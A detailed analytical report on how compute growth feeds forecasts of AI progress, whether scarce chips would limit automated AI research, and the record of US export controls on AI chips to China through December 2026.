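Anthropic's campus at Hubbard, about an hour south of Dallas, already has its funding. Google guaranteed Anthropic's lease and power payments in return for about 20% of the project, which helped the developer, Nexus, arrange a $15 billion loan. Construction is well under way. But the campus will not be connected to any utility, and Nexus has a permit for only 490 of the 1,600 megawatts that Anthropic has agreed to use. The application for the rest was still pending in November, two months before a governor-elect who wants to halt approvals was due to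 take office.

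## Forecasts of AI progress based on compute

Forecasters use the growth of compute to predict how capable AI models will become, so a delayed power plant or a memory shortage can change their predictions. The method relies on regular relationships between the compute that goes into a model and its performance. It takes several steps, and each adds some uncertainty.

### From chips to abilities

The first step is from compute to loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. Hoffmann and colleagues (2022) fitted this relationship to several hundred language models:

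loss = E + A ÷ parameters^α + B ÷ tokens^β

E is the loss that would remain for even a perfect model, because text is partly unpredictable. The other letters are constants that the researchers estimated from the data. They put α at about 0.34, so a tenfold increase in parameters would cut the second term by a little more than half. Cutting it by the same proportion again would take another tenfold increase. Researchers call a formula like this a scaling law.

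Developers also improve their methods and data, so newer models reach the same loss with less compute. Forecasters combine the two kinds of progress:

effective compute = training compute × algorithmic efficiency

If a company triples its training compute and its new methods need only a third as much compute as the old ones, effective compute rises ninefold. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) estimates efficiency by fitting a scaling law to models from different years, allowing for newer models to make better use of their parameters and data. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) estimate the efficiency gain at about 3.5 times a year in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*.

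A direct test in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026) gave a lower figure. Patel and Han trained small models on every combination of public methods and public datasets from 2019 to 2025. At 10¹⁹ FLOP per model, better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better model designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. Together, these gains made training about 44 times as efficient over six years, an improvement of about 1.9 times a year. The test covered only pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns to predict text. It also did not capture much of the value of the newer designs, which is that they make very large training runs possible.

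Loss alone does not show what a model can do, so forecasters need a measure of ability as well. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, uses the time horizon: the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person needs, that a model completes half the time. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many benchmarks into one score. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method behind it, which gives every model an ability and every benchmark a difficulty:

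expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−s × (ability − difficulty)))

Here s is how sharply a benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. A model whose ability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it. The method can compare two models that never took the same test, as long as overlapping results from other models link their tests. The scores don't depend on any assumption about compute, so researchers can use them to check whether ability rises with compute.

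### Three ways to get more training compute

The compute a developer can put into training depends on three things:

compute for training = world stock × developer's share × fraction given to training

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year through 2025, while the world's stock of AI computing power roughly tripled in 2025. OpenAI's share of that stock therefore grew by about a third that year. The training compute of the largest language models grew four- to fivefold a year, though data for closed models are scarce after early 2025.

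A single developer's share of the world's AI compute can't grow forever. Suppose the world stock grows 2.6-fold a year, its latest measured rate, while a developer that starts with 10% of it quadruples its own compute each year. Competitors and other users keep that developer's share from passing 30%.

| Year | World stock (year 0 = 1) | Developer's share | Developer's compute (year 0 = 1) | Growth over the year |
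|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 10% | 1 | – |
| 1 | 2.6 | 15% | 4 | 4.0× |
| 2 | 6.8 | 24% | 16 | 4.0× |
| 3 | 17.6 | 30% | 53 | 3.3× |
| 4 | 45.7 | 30% | 137 | 2.6× |

From the fourth year, the developer's compute can grow only as fast as the world's stock of chips. The developer could still double its training compute by raising the fraction of compute it uses for training from 20% to 40%, but this would be a one-time gain, equal to about nine months of growth at the slower rate.

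In an illustration by Epoch AI, if OpenAI and Anthropic together began with 20% of the world's compute and grew a third faster than the total, they would have 40% after two and a half years and about 80% within five. Sustaining fourfold growth after that would require the industry to more than double its capital spending every year, from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. Epoch AI thinks this would be feasible only if AI had begun to speed up the whole economy dramatically. Progress would continue even without that speed-up, because flat spending still adds chips every year and the chips keep improving.

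### AI 2027's compute forecast

*AI 2027* is a scenario from April 2025 in which AI systems take over AI research and become superhuman by the end of 2027. Its hardware figures come from *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025). Dean expected the world's stock of AI compute to grow 2.25-fold a year and reach the equivalent of 100 million NVIDIA H100 chips by the end of 2027. He got this rate by multiplying a 1.35-fold yearly gain in chip efficiency by a 1.65-fold gain in the quantity of chips. For the quantity, he assumed that packaging and memory capacity would each double every year, then reduced the result because newer chips are harder to make.

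| End of year | Dean (H100e) | Based on Epoch AI's later estimates |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 8.5 million | about 7 million |
| 2025 | 18 million | about 20 million sold, 12–16 million running |
| 2026 | 40 million | about 52 million sold, if growth is 2.6-fold |
| 2027 | 100 million | – |

Dean's figure for 2025 was close, partly because two errors offset each other. Dean started from too high a stock but expected it only to double in 2025, when it roughly tripled. If the 2026 extrapolation is about right, the stock needs to grow only 1.9-fold in 2027 to reach the forecast 100 million, so the forecast now looks slightly low.

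Dean was less accurate about the cause of shortages. He thought processor wafers were very unlikely to limit production before 2028, but by early 2026 TSMC was calling its own wafer supply the main bottleneck. He had assumed that AI chips could take a growing share of TSMC's lines without much difficulty.

Dean also expected the leading company's share to grow 1.5-fold a year, which, combined with growth in the total stock, would multiply its compute by 3.4 each year. OpenAI's compute grew faster than that in 2025, from about 400,000 H100e to 1.7 million. Dean forecast that the leader would have 15 to 20 million by the end of 2027. OpenAI's internal forecast for that year was a "low double-digit" number of gigawatts, and at Abilene's ratio of chips to power, 12 gigawatts would support about 15 million H100e. This agreement supports the scenario's assumptions about chips, but it is much weaker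 evidence about whether AI will take over research on the scenario's schedule, which depends on what developers can do with the chips.

### Lead times and scaling to 2030

In 2024, Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* examined four possible limits: electricity, chip production, training data and communication delays inside a cluster. It concluded that a training run of about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, about 10,000 times the compute used to train GPT-4, would probably be feasible by 2030, and that electricity and chip production would be the tightest limits.

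At 40% utilisation and 16-bit precision, a run of that size lasting 180 days would need about 32 million H100s, twice the world's operating total at the end of 2025. At Abilene's efficiency, that much compute would draw 26 gigawatts. If new sites keep gaining about 40% more compute per megawatt each year, it would draw closer to 7 gigawatts in 2030. That is still three times the planned IT power of the largest site in Epoch AI's database, so a developer would probably have to train across several campuses.

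In 2025 Epoch AI argued that compute growth would soon slow for a different reason, which is that larger amounts of compute take longer to obtain. A company can rent a few thousand GPUs almost immediately and buy tens of thousands in about half a year. A very large data centre takes two to three years to build, and a new leading-edge chip factory takes four to five. Epoch AI estimated that every tenfold increase in a company's compute adds about a year to this lead time. It also expected investors to scale up in stages and wait for the returns from one stage before paying for the next, so every delay would push back all the later stages. If the trend at the time continued, a company would own a trillion dollars' worth of compute around 2030. Epoch AI estimated that lengthening lead times would delay this to around 2035.

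Investors have so far funded compute without waiting for revenue. Lenders financed much of Anthropic's building programme before its revenue rose sharply, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times as much as in 2025. Epoch AI had based its trend on growth of only 2.2 times a year. The predicted physical lead times have proved more accurate, since large campuses do take two years or more to build and TSMC's next factories will not relieve the wafer shortage before 2027. Spending in advance keeps these delays from slowing companies down as long as they correctly predict how much compute they will need.

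### Time horizons if compute slows

Whitfill and colleagues turned the connection between compute and ability into a forecast. They assumed that a model's time horizon depends on its effective compute, and that algorithms improve according to:

growth in A per year ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

A is algorithmic efficiency and E is the compute spent on experiments. The constant β captures how much harder new ideas become to find as methods improve, and λ captures how much extra experiments help. If E grows at a steady rate, A eventually grows at λ ÷ β times that rate. Both parts of effective compute then follow the growth of a company's research compute, and so does the time horizon:

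growth rate of time horizon = constant × growth rate of compute

These rates are exponential, so if a company quadruples its compute every year, halving its rate means it doubles its compute every year instead. Under the model, a horizon that had doubled every 7 months would then double every 14 months.

The researchers tested one part of this on the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, whose models differ in size but share the same methods within each family. A single slope connecting compute to time horizon explained 91% of the variation that remained after they allowed for differences between model families and benchmarks. The figure rose to 95% when they corrected for how efficiently the developers had divided compute between parameters and data. They did not consider the result decisive, because it came from only two families and the curve flattened a little at the top.

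They then used OpenAI's own spending projections, in which compute growth slows from about 2028. Models would reach 50% reliability on month-long tasks in 2033, instead of 2029 on the old trend. Reaching 80% reliability would take seven years longer than on the old trend. Harder goals are delayed more because more of the progress towards them would happen during the slowdown.

Time horizons have since grown much faster than the model predicts. In November 2026 METR reported, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months and had reached up to 27 hours on a new set of tasks. At that pace, they would reach a month of work, about 167 hours, in the second half of 2027, before the projected slowdown starts. Doubling every 3.6 months instead of every 7 is nearly twice the growth rate, but compute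 growth has not doubled, so either the constant in the equation has changed or something besides compute is now contributing. The model could still be right that a compute slowdown would delay progress, but its projected dates are outdated.

### Progress beyond the growth of compute

One candidate is reinforcement learning. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best ECI score began rising 90% faster in April 2024, around the time developers turned to training reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. METR's time horizons began growing 40% faster that October. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) reports strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures and attributes it to reasoning models.

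A forecast based only on pretraining compute would have missed most of the improvement from OpenAI's GPT-4o to o3. Lorica (2026) points out in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that the two models had roughly the same pretraining loss, but GPT-4o had a capability score of 127 and o3 had a score of 149. By comparison, Epoch AI puts the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 at about 8 points.

In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (2026), Epoch AI estimated that the price of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. Cheaper chips explain only a small part of this, since their price-performance has historically improved by about 30% a year. Even if a company's stock of chips stopped growing, the same chips could do much more work a year later.

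Progress in pretraining has also sped up. On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the loss of the company's models since GPT-3.5. His *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) proposed loss as a shared measure for AI companies. Two days later, METR's *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fitted two straight lines to the losses of the 13 models. Loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. A scaling law would suggest a slowdown instead, because each further reduction in loss takes a larger increase in compute.

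This apparent breakthrough in algorithms may partly be the delayed effect of more compute. In *gw's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, and that solving the problem let it apply two years of accumulated research all at once and use chips that had been available for some time. Two pieces of evidence fit this account. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that loss had barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, and OpenAI's first training run on more than 100,000 GPUs came in 2026. If gw is right, the pace of improvement should fall once OpenAI has caught up.

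The measurements also have weaknesses. OpenAI tested the models on a small sample of its own code, and changes in how models divide text into tokens may affect the comparison. Loss also leaves out reinforcement learning. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), considers loss a good way to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but not a complete measure of the finished model.

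Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) reports that Google DeepMind attributed the unusually high score of its Gemini 4 Argon model to more compute and organisational investment, and saw no significant speed-up from AI assistance. A month later the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, said AI's help in building newer models was a major factor in recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The two accounts are hard to reconcile, and neither includes figures that would let outsiders separate the causes.

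### Would scarce compute restrain automated research?

AI systems do a growing part of AI research. At Anthropic, the share of research and development that they complete with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August, according to Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* An intelligence explosion is a feedback loop in which better AI does more research, which produces better AI, so that years of progress happen in months. It could happen through software alone, without new chips, but the main disagreement is over whether a fixed stock of chips would stop it.

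Economists describe the loop with a number called r:

r = growth rate of algorithmic efficiency ÷ growth rate of research inputs

If r is 1.5, doubling the total research effort would make AI 2^1.5, or about 2.8, times as efficient, so the same chips could run 2.8 times as many AI researchers. Each round of improvement would give a larger boost to the next. If r is below 1, the difficulty of finding new ideas grows faster than the workforce, and progress slows. Chan and colleagues cite estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 from three fields of AI research. At those values, and with no other bottleneck, progress would become ten times as fast within about 18 months of full automation.

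Compute is the most obvious other bottleneck, because researchers have to test their ideas on chips. A standard economic formula shows how much this could matter:

research effort = (½ × compute^ρ + ½ × labour^ρ)^(1 ÷ ρ)

The number ρ measures how easily labour can replace compute. The table shows how many times larger total research effort would become if compute stayed fixed.

| Can labour replace compute? | 10 times the labour | 100 times the labour |
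|---|---|---|
| Easily (ρ = 0.5) | 4.3 | 30 |
| Partly (ρ near 0) | 3.2 | 10 |
| Poorly (ρ = −1) | 1.8 | 2.0 |

In the last row, even an unlimited number of AI researchers could at most double the research effort. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to find out which case is realistic, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. In their basic model, labour and compute were substitutes. In a second version, which allowed for the growing size of the best AI models, they were complements, as in the last row. The data are not enough to show which result is right, and they come from years when people did nearly all the research.

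The argument that compute would be a bottleneck rests on how little each AI researcher would have. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) separates the compute needed for experiments, for running AI researchers and for training new models, any of which could run short. The compute for running researchers may be the easiest to supply. Chan and colleagues estimate that one leading developer's chips could support the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, once AI reaches expert level, if it takes as much compute to run as today's models. Dean's scenario has a million copies thinking at 50 times human speed on about 6% of the leader's compute, with another 35% for experiments. Each copy would have about 5 to 7 H100e for its experiments. By comparison, OpenAI had roughly 870,000 H100e for research at the end of 2025, or 290 per researcher if it had 3,000 researchers.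 The gap would be even wider per hour of thinking, because each copy would think 50 times as fast as a human.

The counterargument is that better researchers need fewer or smaller experiments. They can choose more promising ideas, find bugs before a run starts, and test on small models before extrapolating to large ones. More efficient algorithms also let the same chips run more experiments of a given quality. Chan and colleagues, who include Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic, conclude that whether software alone could produce an explosion depends on whether useful experiments have to grow in step with the largest training runs. If they do, the limited data suggest that it could not.

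Some ideas seem to work only at large scale. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives an invented example in which a new design improves efficiency by 10% in a small training run and fourfold in one 100,000 times as large. If companies discover a method and then train it on much more compute, they will credit the algorithm with gains that partly came from scale, which makes r look too high. Davidson thinks the error is small because companies probably compare models only a few months apart. But his illustrative figures reduce a yearly gain of 3.3 times to 2.5, which would cut r by about a quarter. That would lower the range for r from 1.2–1.9 to 0.9–1.4, so even a modest error could matter at the lower end.

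The best recent evidence comes from METR's investigation of Anthropic, which Mowshowitz (2026) recounts in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR found that the company's capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as before, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, and attributed most of the acceleration to AI. It saw no bottleneck ahead, but Anthropic redacted much of the supporting analysis.

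Cotra (2026) estimates how much extra research labour this implies in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Since compute growth did not speed up, algorithms had to improve more than twice as fast to double overall progress. If algorithms had accounted for 60% of progress before, for example, they would need to improve 2.7 times as fast. Cotra assumes that labour and compute matter about equally, as in the middle row of the table, so research labour has to rise by the square of 2.7, or about sevenfold. After allowing for ideas becoming harder to find, she estimates a roughly tenfold increase, close to the 12-fold boost that Anthropic's staff informally reported. The agreement is encouraging, but people often misjudge how much a tool speeds up their work.

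Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, concludes more narrowly that doubling the pace of progress without faster compute growth counts against the view that extra labour barely helps. It does not rule out a limit at several times today's pace, he argues, because Anthropic has not yet reached that pace.

The acceleration might also have a different cause. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist argues in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread begun in 2024, that OpenAI's rate of progress doubled when it introduced reasoning models in 2024, and that Anthropic's doubled only in late 2025. The industry's frontier did not speed up twice. Anthropic may simply have got the same benefit from reinforcement learning a year later, in which case its record would be weak evidence about automated research. METR's redacted evidence might show whether this is what happened, but outsiders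 cannot check it.

Companies could narrow the dispute over how easily research labour can replace compute by publishing how they divide research spending between staff, experiments and running automated AI researchers. They could also train their newest algorithms with last year's amount of compute. Chan and colleagues want governments to consider requiring reports of this kind. The value of owning chips also depends on how easily labour replaces compute. If it does so easily, a developer with a modest cluster and excellent automated researchers could catch up with a developer that has a larger cluster. If not, automation would give every developer a limited boost, and the one with the most chips for experiments would stay ahead.

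## The record of export controls on China

A government that could withhold chips would have some power over who develops advanced AI. The United States has tried to use that power against China since October 2022, and its export controls are the main real-world test of whether a chokepoint in the supply chain gives control. The foreign direct product rule extends these controls to many chips made abroad with American technology, so Washington can forbid TSMC from making advanced chips for Huawei, China's leading designer of AI accelerators. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, publishes the rules and decides on licences.

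### The limits of 2022 and 2023

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) restricted advanced chips, computers containing them and some chipmaking equipment. A chip needed a licence for China only if it reached the limits for both arithmetic and communication speed. The communication limit was 600 gigabytes a second to and from other chips, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Summary of ECCN Changes* (2022). The bureau applied a presumption of denial to most buyers, meaning it would normally refuse them a licence.

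NVIDIA's A100 and H100 reached both limits, so the company made versions for China, the A800 and H800, which exchanged data with other chips at 400 gigabytes a second and therefore needed no licence. The H800 matched the H100's speed in the low-precision arithmetic used in AI training. DeepSeek trained V3 on H800s, showing that good software can partly make up for slower connections between chips.

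In October 2023 BIS dropped the communication limit, around which NVIDIA had designed its Chinese products, as CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out. The new rule used two measures:

total processing performance (TPP) = trillions of operations per second × length of the numbers in bits

performance density = TPP ÷ area of the die in square millimetres

An H100 does 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, which gives it a TPP of about 15,800. The density measure covers small, efficient chips that a buyer could combine in large numbers to match a few big ones.

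| Chip | TPP | Performance density | Licence needed for China from late 2023? |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 and H800 | 15,800 | 19 | Yes |
| A100 and A800 | 5,000 | 6.0 | Yes |
| H20 | 2,370 | 2.9 | No |

NVIDIA designed the H20 to comply with this rule. According to the trade publication Export Compliance Daily, the lower tier of controls started at a TPP of 2,400 with a density of 1.6, or a TPP of 1,600 with a density of 3.2. The H20 falls just short of both thresholds. It has 15% of the H100's arithmetic speed, but its memory is about 20% faster, which makes it much more useful for inference than one would expect from its TPP.

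### Memory, the AI Diffusion Rule and the Gulf

In December 2024, BIS extended its controls to memory, restricting HBM with a bandwidth of more than 2 gigabytes a second per square millimetre, which covered every type then in production. It also added chipmaking equipment to the controls and put 140 companies on its list of restricted buyers. Chinese buyers had time to prepare, and Samsung shipped an estimated 7 million HBM stacks to China that month, enough for 875,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C accelerators at eight stacks each.

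In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have extended licensing to the whole world to stop China from getting restricted chips through other countries. Close allies could have bought freely, while most other countries would have been limited to about 790 million TPP each up to 2027, equal to some 50,000 H100s. Approved companies would have had ways to exceed that limit. Industry and several allies protested, and in May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule.

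The US government negotiated with individual countries instead. In November 2025 the Commerce Department allowed G42 of Abu Dhabi and Humain of Saudi Arabia to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s each. If that means 35,000 GPUs, each company's allowance comes to nearly 90,000 H100e, slightly more than Epoch AI's estimate for Huawei's Horinger campus.

### The H20 and the H200

American policy on NVIDIA's sales to China reversed several times. In April 2025 the government told NVIDIA that it now needed a licence to sell its H20 chip there, and the company wrote off $4.5 billion, mostly for stock and purchase commitments it could no longer use. In July the government said it would grant the licences, and in August NVIDIA agreed to give the government 15% of the revenue from those sales.

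On 8 December 2025 President Trump announced that China could buy the much faster H200 in exchange for a 25% payment to the US government, according to JD Supra. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put this into effect in January, replacing the presumption of denial with case-by-case review. To qualify, chips had to have a total processing performance below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second, according to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026). AMD's MI325X is just within these limits, at about 20,900 and 6,000, while NVIDIA's B200 exceeds both, at about 36,000 and 8,000.

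The H200 has nearly seven times the arithmetic speed of the H20, which the US government had blocked only eight months earlier. The government justified the sales on commercial as well as strategic grounds. In a statement from the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the bureau, said controlled sales would strengthen the American technology ecosystem. Buyers had to screen their own customers, and an independent laboratory in the United States had to test the chips. Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) explains that sending the chips through the United States also let the government collect its 25% as a tariff.

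The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three unnamed people who allege that Kessler pressed his staff to approve sales faster.

NVIDIA sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products to China in the quarter to 25 October 2026, according to Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). This was only 2% of the company's revenue, but at $25,000 to $30,000 a chip it would be 80,000 to 96,000 chips, or about as much compute as the whole of Horinger. On 17 November Colette Kress, then NVIDIA's interim chief executive, said the company had stopped shipping these products to China. She gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent.

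### The rules in December 2026

Chinese companies can also use American chips by renting time in data centres abroad. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since 19 November, requires exporters to get a licence for chips they know will supply significant computing to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo, or to those companies' foreign subsidiaries.

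"Significant" means more than 12 million TPP, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). That is about 760 H100s, or four to five racks of Blackwell GPUs. The limit applies to the combined total of networked data centres. A tenant just under it could train a model like DeepSeek-V3 in about five months, but would need more than 30 years to match a 90-day run on 100,000 H100s. The limit therefore allows research and smaller models but rules out frontier training.

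Data centres that already serve such customers at this scale have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence. The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, which choose products or posts for users. The exemption will be hard to police because the same GPUs can also do work that requires a licence.

The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion to China. Companies with American headquarters are exempt if the exporter files reports. Foundries and packaging companies must check some chip designers more strictly. BIS has also formally removed the AI Diffusion Rule, which was still in its regulations. Unusually, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) credits the Treasury and the National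 Security Council with writing the rule.

| Item | Position for China in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Blackwell and newer accelerators | Licence needed, normally refused |
| H200 and slower chips above the 2023 limits | Licence needed, case-by-case review; NVIDIA has stopped shipping Hopper products |
| High-bandwidth memory | Licence needed |
| EUV machines | The Dutch government has not licensed exports |
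| Rented computing abroad above 12 million TPP | Licence needed, case-by-case review |

Much of the older chipmaking equipment remains available to China. In April 2026 the chairmen of two House committees called for tighter limits, according to Reuters' *US lawmakers push for tighter curbs on China's access to chipmaking tools* (2026). FDD's *Congress Targets Advanced Chip-Making Equipment To Stifle Chinese Progress in AI Race* (2026) reports that a bill from the same month would tighten American controls and press the Netherlands and Japan to match them.

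### Smuggling

The best-known estimate of smuggling comes from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. In June 2025 it estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. The range is wide because smuggled chips leave few records, so the researchers had to combine indirect evidence such as press reports and online listings.

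Prosecutors have dealt with only a small part of this trade. On the day Trump announced the H200 policy, the Justice Department unsealed a case over $160 million of H100s and H200s that it said the defendants had exported or tried to export. It put seizures of chips and cash at more than $50 million, while Introl's *BIS H200 Export Policy Shift* instead gives $160 million as the value of the chips seized. One company and its owner had already pleaded guilty. At $25,000 to $30,000 each, $160 million would buy about 6,000 chips, or 4% of the median estimate for 2024. Singapore charged three men with fraud in 2025 over servers worth about $390 million.

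### Megaspeed and the crisis at NVIDIA

The most prominent inquiry is examining whether some of the NVIDIA chips bought by Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company, reached China. Jensen Huang had an undisclosed relationship with Alice Huang, a former Megaspeed executive who is not related to him. CBS News' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang resigns* (2026) reports that US intelligence agencies suspect her of spying for China, and that Trump said the FBI was investigating the pair's romantic and business ties.

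Jensen Huang resigned on 12 November, and Kress, the chief financial officer, became interim chief executive. According to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Restores Jensen Huang as CEO After 11-Day Leadership Gap* (2026), the board voted unanimously on 22 November to bring Huang back and announced it the next day. Huang is again president, chief executive and a director, while an independent investigation continues. NVIDIA also appointed its first chair, Harvey Jones.

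The board said information from the US government had made it confident that Huang was not a security risk, according to *‘I can’t wait to get back to work’* (Stanciuc, 2026). The administration that provided this information wanted Huang back. *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026) reports that Trump phoned Huang twice during the absence and that Vice President JD Vance offered to have officials reassure the board.

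On 3 December Huang told the Senate Banking Committee that he believed computers containing NVIDIA chips were being smuggled into China. In his written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), he said he believed NVIDIA had not sold restricted chips to any customer it thought was diverting them, and that he had not thought Megaspeed was doing so. Both statements concern what he and NVIDIA believed, so they could be true even if Megaspeed did divert chips. He also denied giving Alice Huang confidential information or believing she was a spy.

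Senator Elizabeth Warren accused Huang at the hearing of lying to the public and to investors to justify sales to China, according to Hendrix (2026), *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*. Her accusation is unproven, as are the suspicions about Megaspeed and Alice Huang. Some lawmakers are also investigating the regulators. House Democrats want records that might show whether officials mishandled the Megaspeed case, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026). The Senate committee has authorised a subpoena for Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, in case he does not appear voluntarily on 17 December.

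The affair exposes a practical weakness in the controls. BIS relies on sellers to check their customers, and a seller loses revenue when it finds a problem. NVIDIA has now created a chief compliance officer, a vice president of global intelligence and a board committee on export controls. It has developed software to help detect smuggled chips.

### China's compute and chip production

Chinese companies owned about 5% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, or about a million H100e, not counting smuggled chips or rented capacity. The median estimate for 2024 is 140,000 smuggled chips, which would raise that total by about 14% if all were H100s. The H100e also undervalues the H20, since a million H20s would count as only 150,000 H100e. Even with these corrections, China's total would remain far below the American one.

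Huawei's output is uncertain. Kessler told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei would make no more than 200,000 Ascend chips that year. Three months later Bloomberg reported that the company planned to make about 600,000 of its 910C accelerators in 2026. A 910C has roughly three-quarters of an H100's peak speed, so 600,000 of them would equal about 450,000 H100e. Broadcom shipped more than four times that much computing power for Google in the third quarter of 2026 alone.

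TSMC made some of Huawei's earlier chips. Gregory Allen of the think tank CSIS estimated in March 2025 that TSMC had produced more than 2 million Ascend dies for Huawei through another company before cutting that customer off. Each 910C accelerator uses two dies, so these could have supplied up to a million accelerators. Production figures from this period therefore overstate what China's own factories could produce.

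SMIC, China's largest foundry, makes Huawei's chips without EUV machines. It instead uses several masks to pattern each of the finest layers, which is slower. It made Huawei's 910C on a process comparable to the 7-nanometre one that TSMC introduced in 2018. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a Chinese team had built a prototype EUV machine, which produced extreme ultraviolet light but had not yet made working chips. The government hoped it would do so by 2028.

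Memory may be the tighter limit. China's main memory maker, CXMT, started years behind the three big HBM suppliers, so Huawei relied at first on imported HBM. Huawei announced in September 2025 that its Ascend 950 would use HBM of its own design, but there are no reliable public figures for how much it can produce. FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that supports tighter controls, argues that the United States has little direct leverage over China's progress in memory and packaging, and wants Congress to concentrate on equipment for making processor dies.

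### Chinese models

China's models are much closer to the frontier than its share of compute would suggest. Epoch AI calculated in early 2026 that they had trailed American models by an average of about seven months since 2023. Chinese models' share of the world's AI token usage rose from about 1% in 2025 to 30% in 2026, according to FDD Action. That figure measures usage rather than quality, and many of the models are free to download and cheap to run anywhere.

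Training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year and algorithms have improved 1.9- to 3.5-fold a year, so effective compute has grown between 7.6- and 17.5-fold a year. At those rates, a developer with equally good methods and a tenth of the training compute would be roughly 10 to 14 months behind. The observed lag is shorter, so Chinese developers have either found ways to make up for scarce chips or concentrated the chips they have on training.

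DeepSeek's experience suggests that Chinese chips are easier to use for inference than for training. In August 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that the company had tried to train its next model on Ascend chips, failed because of technical problems, and gone back to NVIDIA's for training while keeping the Ascends for inference. DeepSeek has since made progress in using Ascends for inference. According to TechNode, it said in December 2026 that Ascend 950s were handling substantial live traffic for its V4.1 Flash model.

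### Why it is hard to isolate the effect of the controls

Nobody can observe how China's AI industry would have developed without the controls, and several other things changed at the same time. For example, Chinese companies stockpiled chips, memory and equipment before each rule took effect, so a restriction could take a year or more to have its full effect. DeepSeek-V3 was trained on chips that NVIDIA could legally sell to China when it launched them. Many commentators took the model as evidence that the controls had failed, but it shows the weakness of the 2022 limits and is little evidence about the later ones.

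Part of China's computing supply is hidden because it is rented. Senator Tim Scott, the chairman of the banking committee, cited reports of Chinese developers using advanced American chips in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* lists third-party computing (capacity supplied by another company) among the parts of the supply chain still open to China, along with licensed chips, some equipment and open-source technology.

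Distillation, or training a model on a stronger model's outputs, can partly replace compute. The weaker model learns from finished answers, so its developer avoids much of the trial and error behind them. In September 2026 three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an industrial scale. The practice is common and not in itself illegal, although OpenAI and Anthropic restrict it in their terms of use. In November Reuters cited one US official as saying that Washington regards distillation as the main reason for the narrowing gap between American and Chinese models, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. If the official is right, a short lag mainly reflects how easy it is to follow a leader, and Chinese developers might struggle to overtake American ones.

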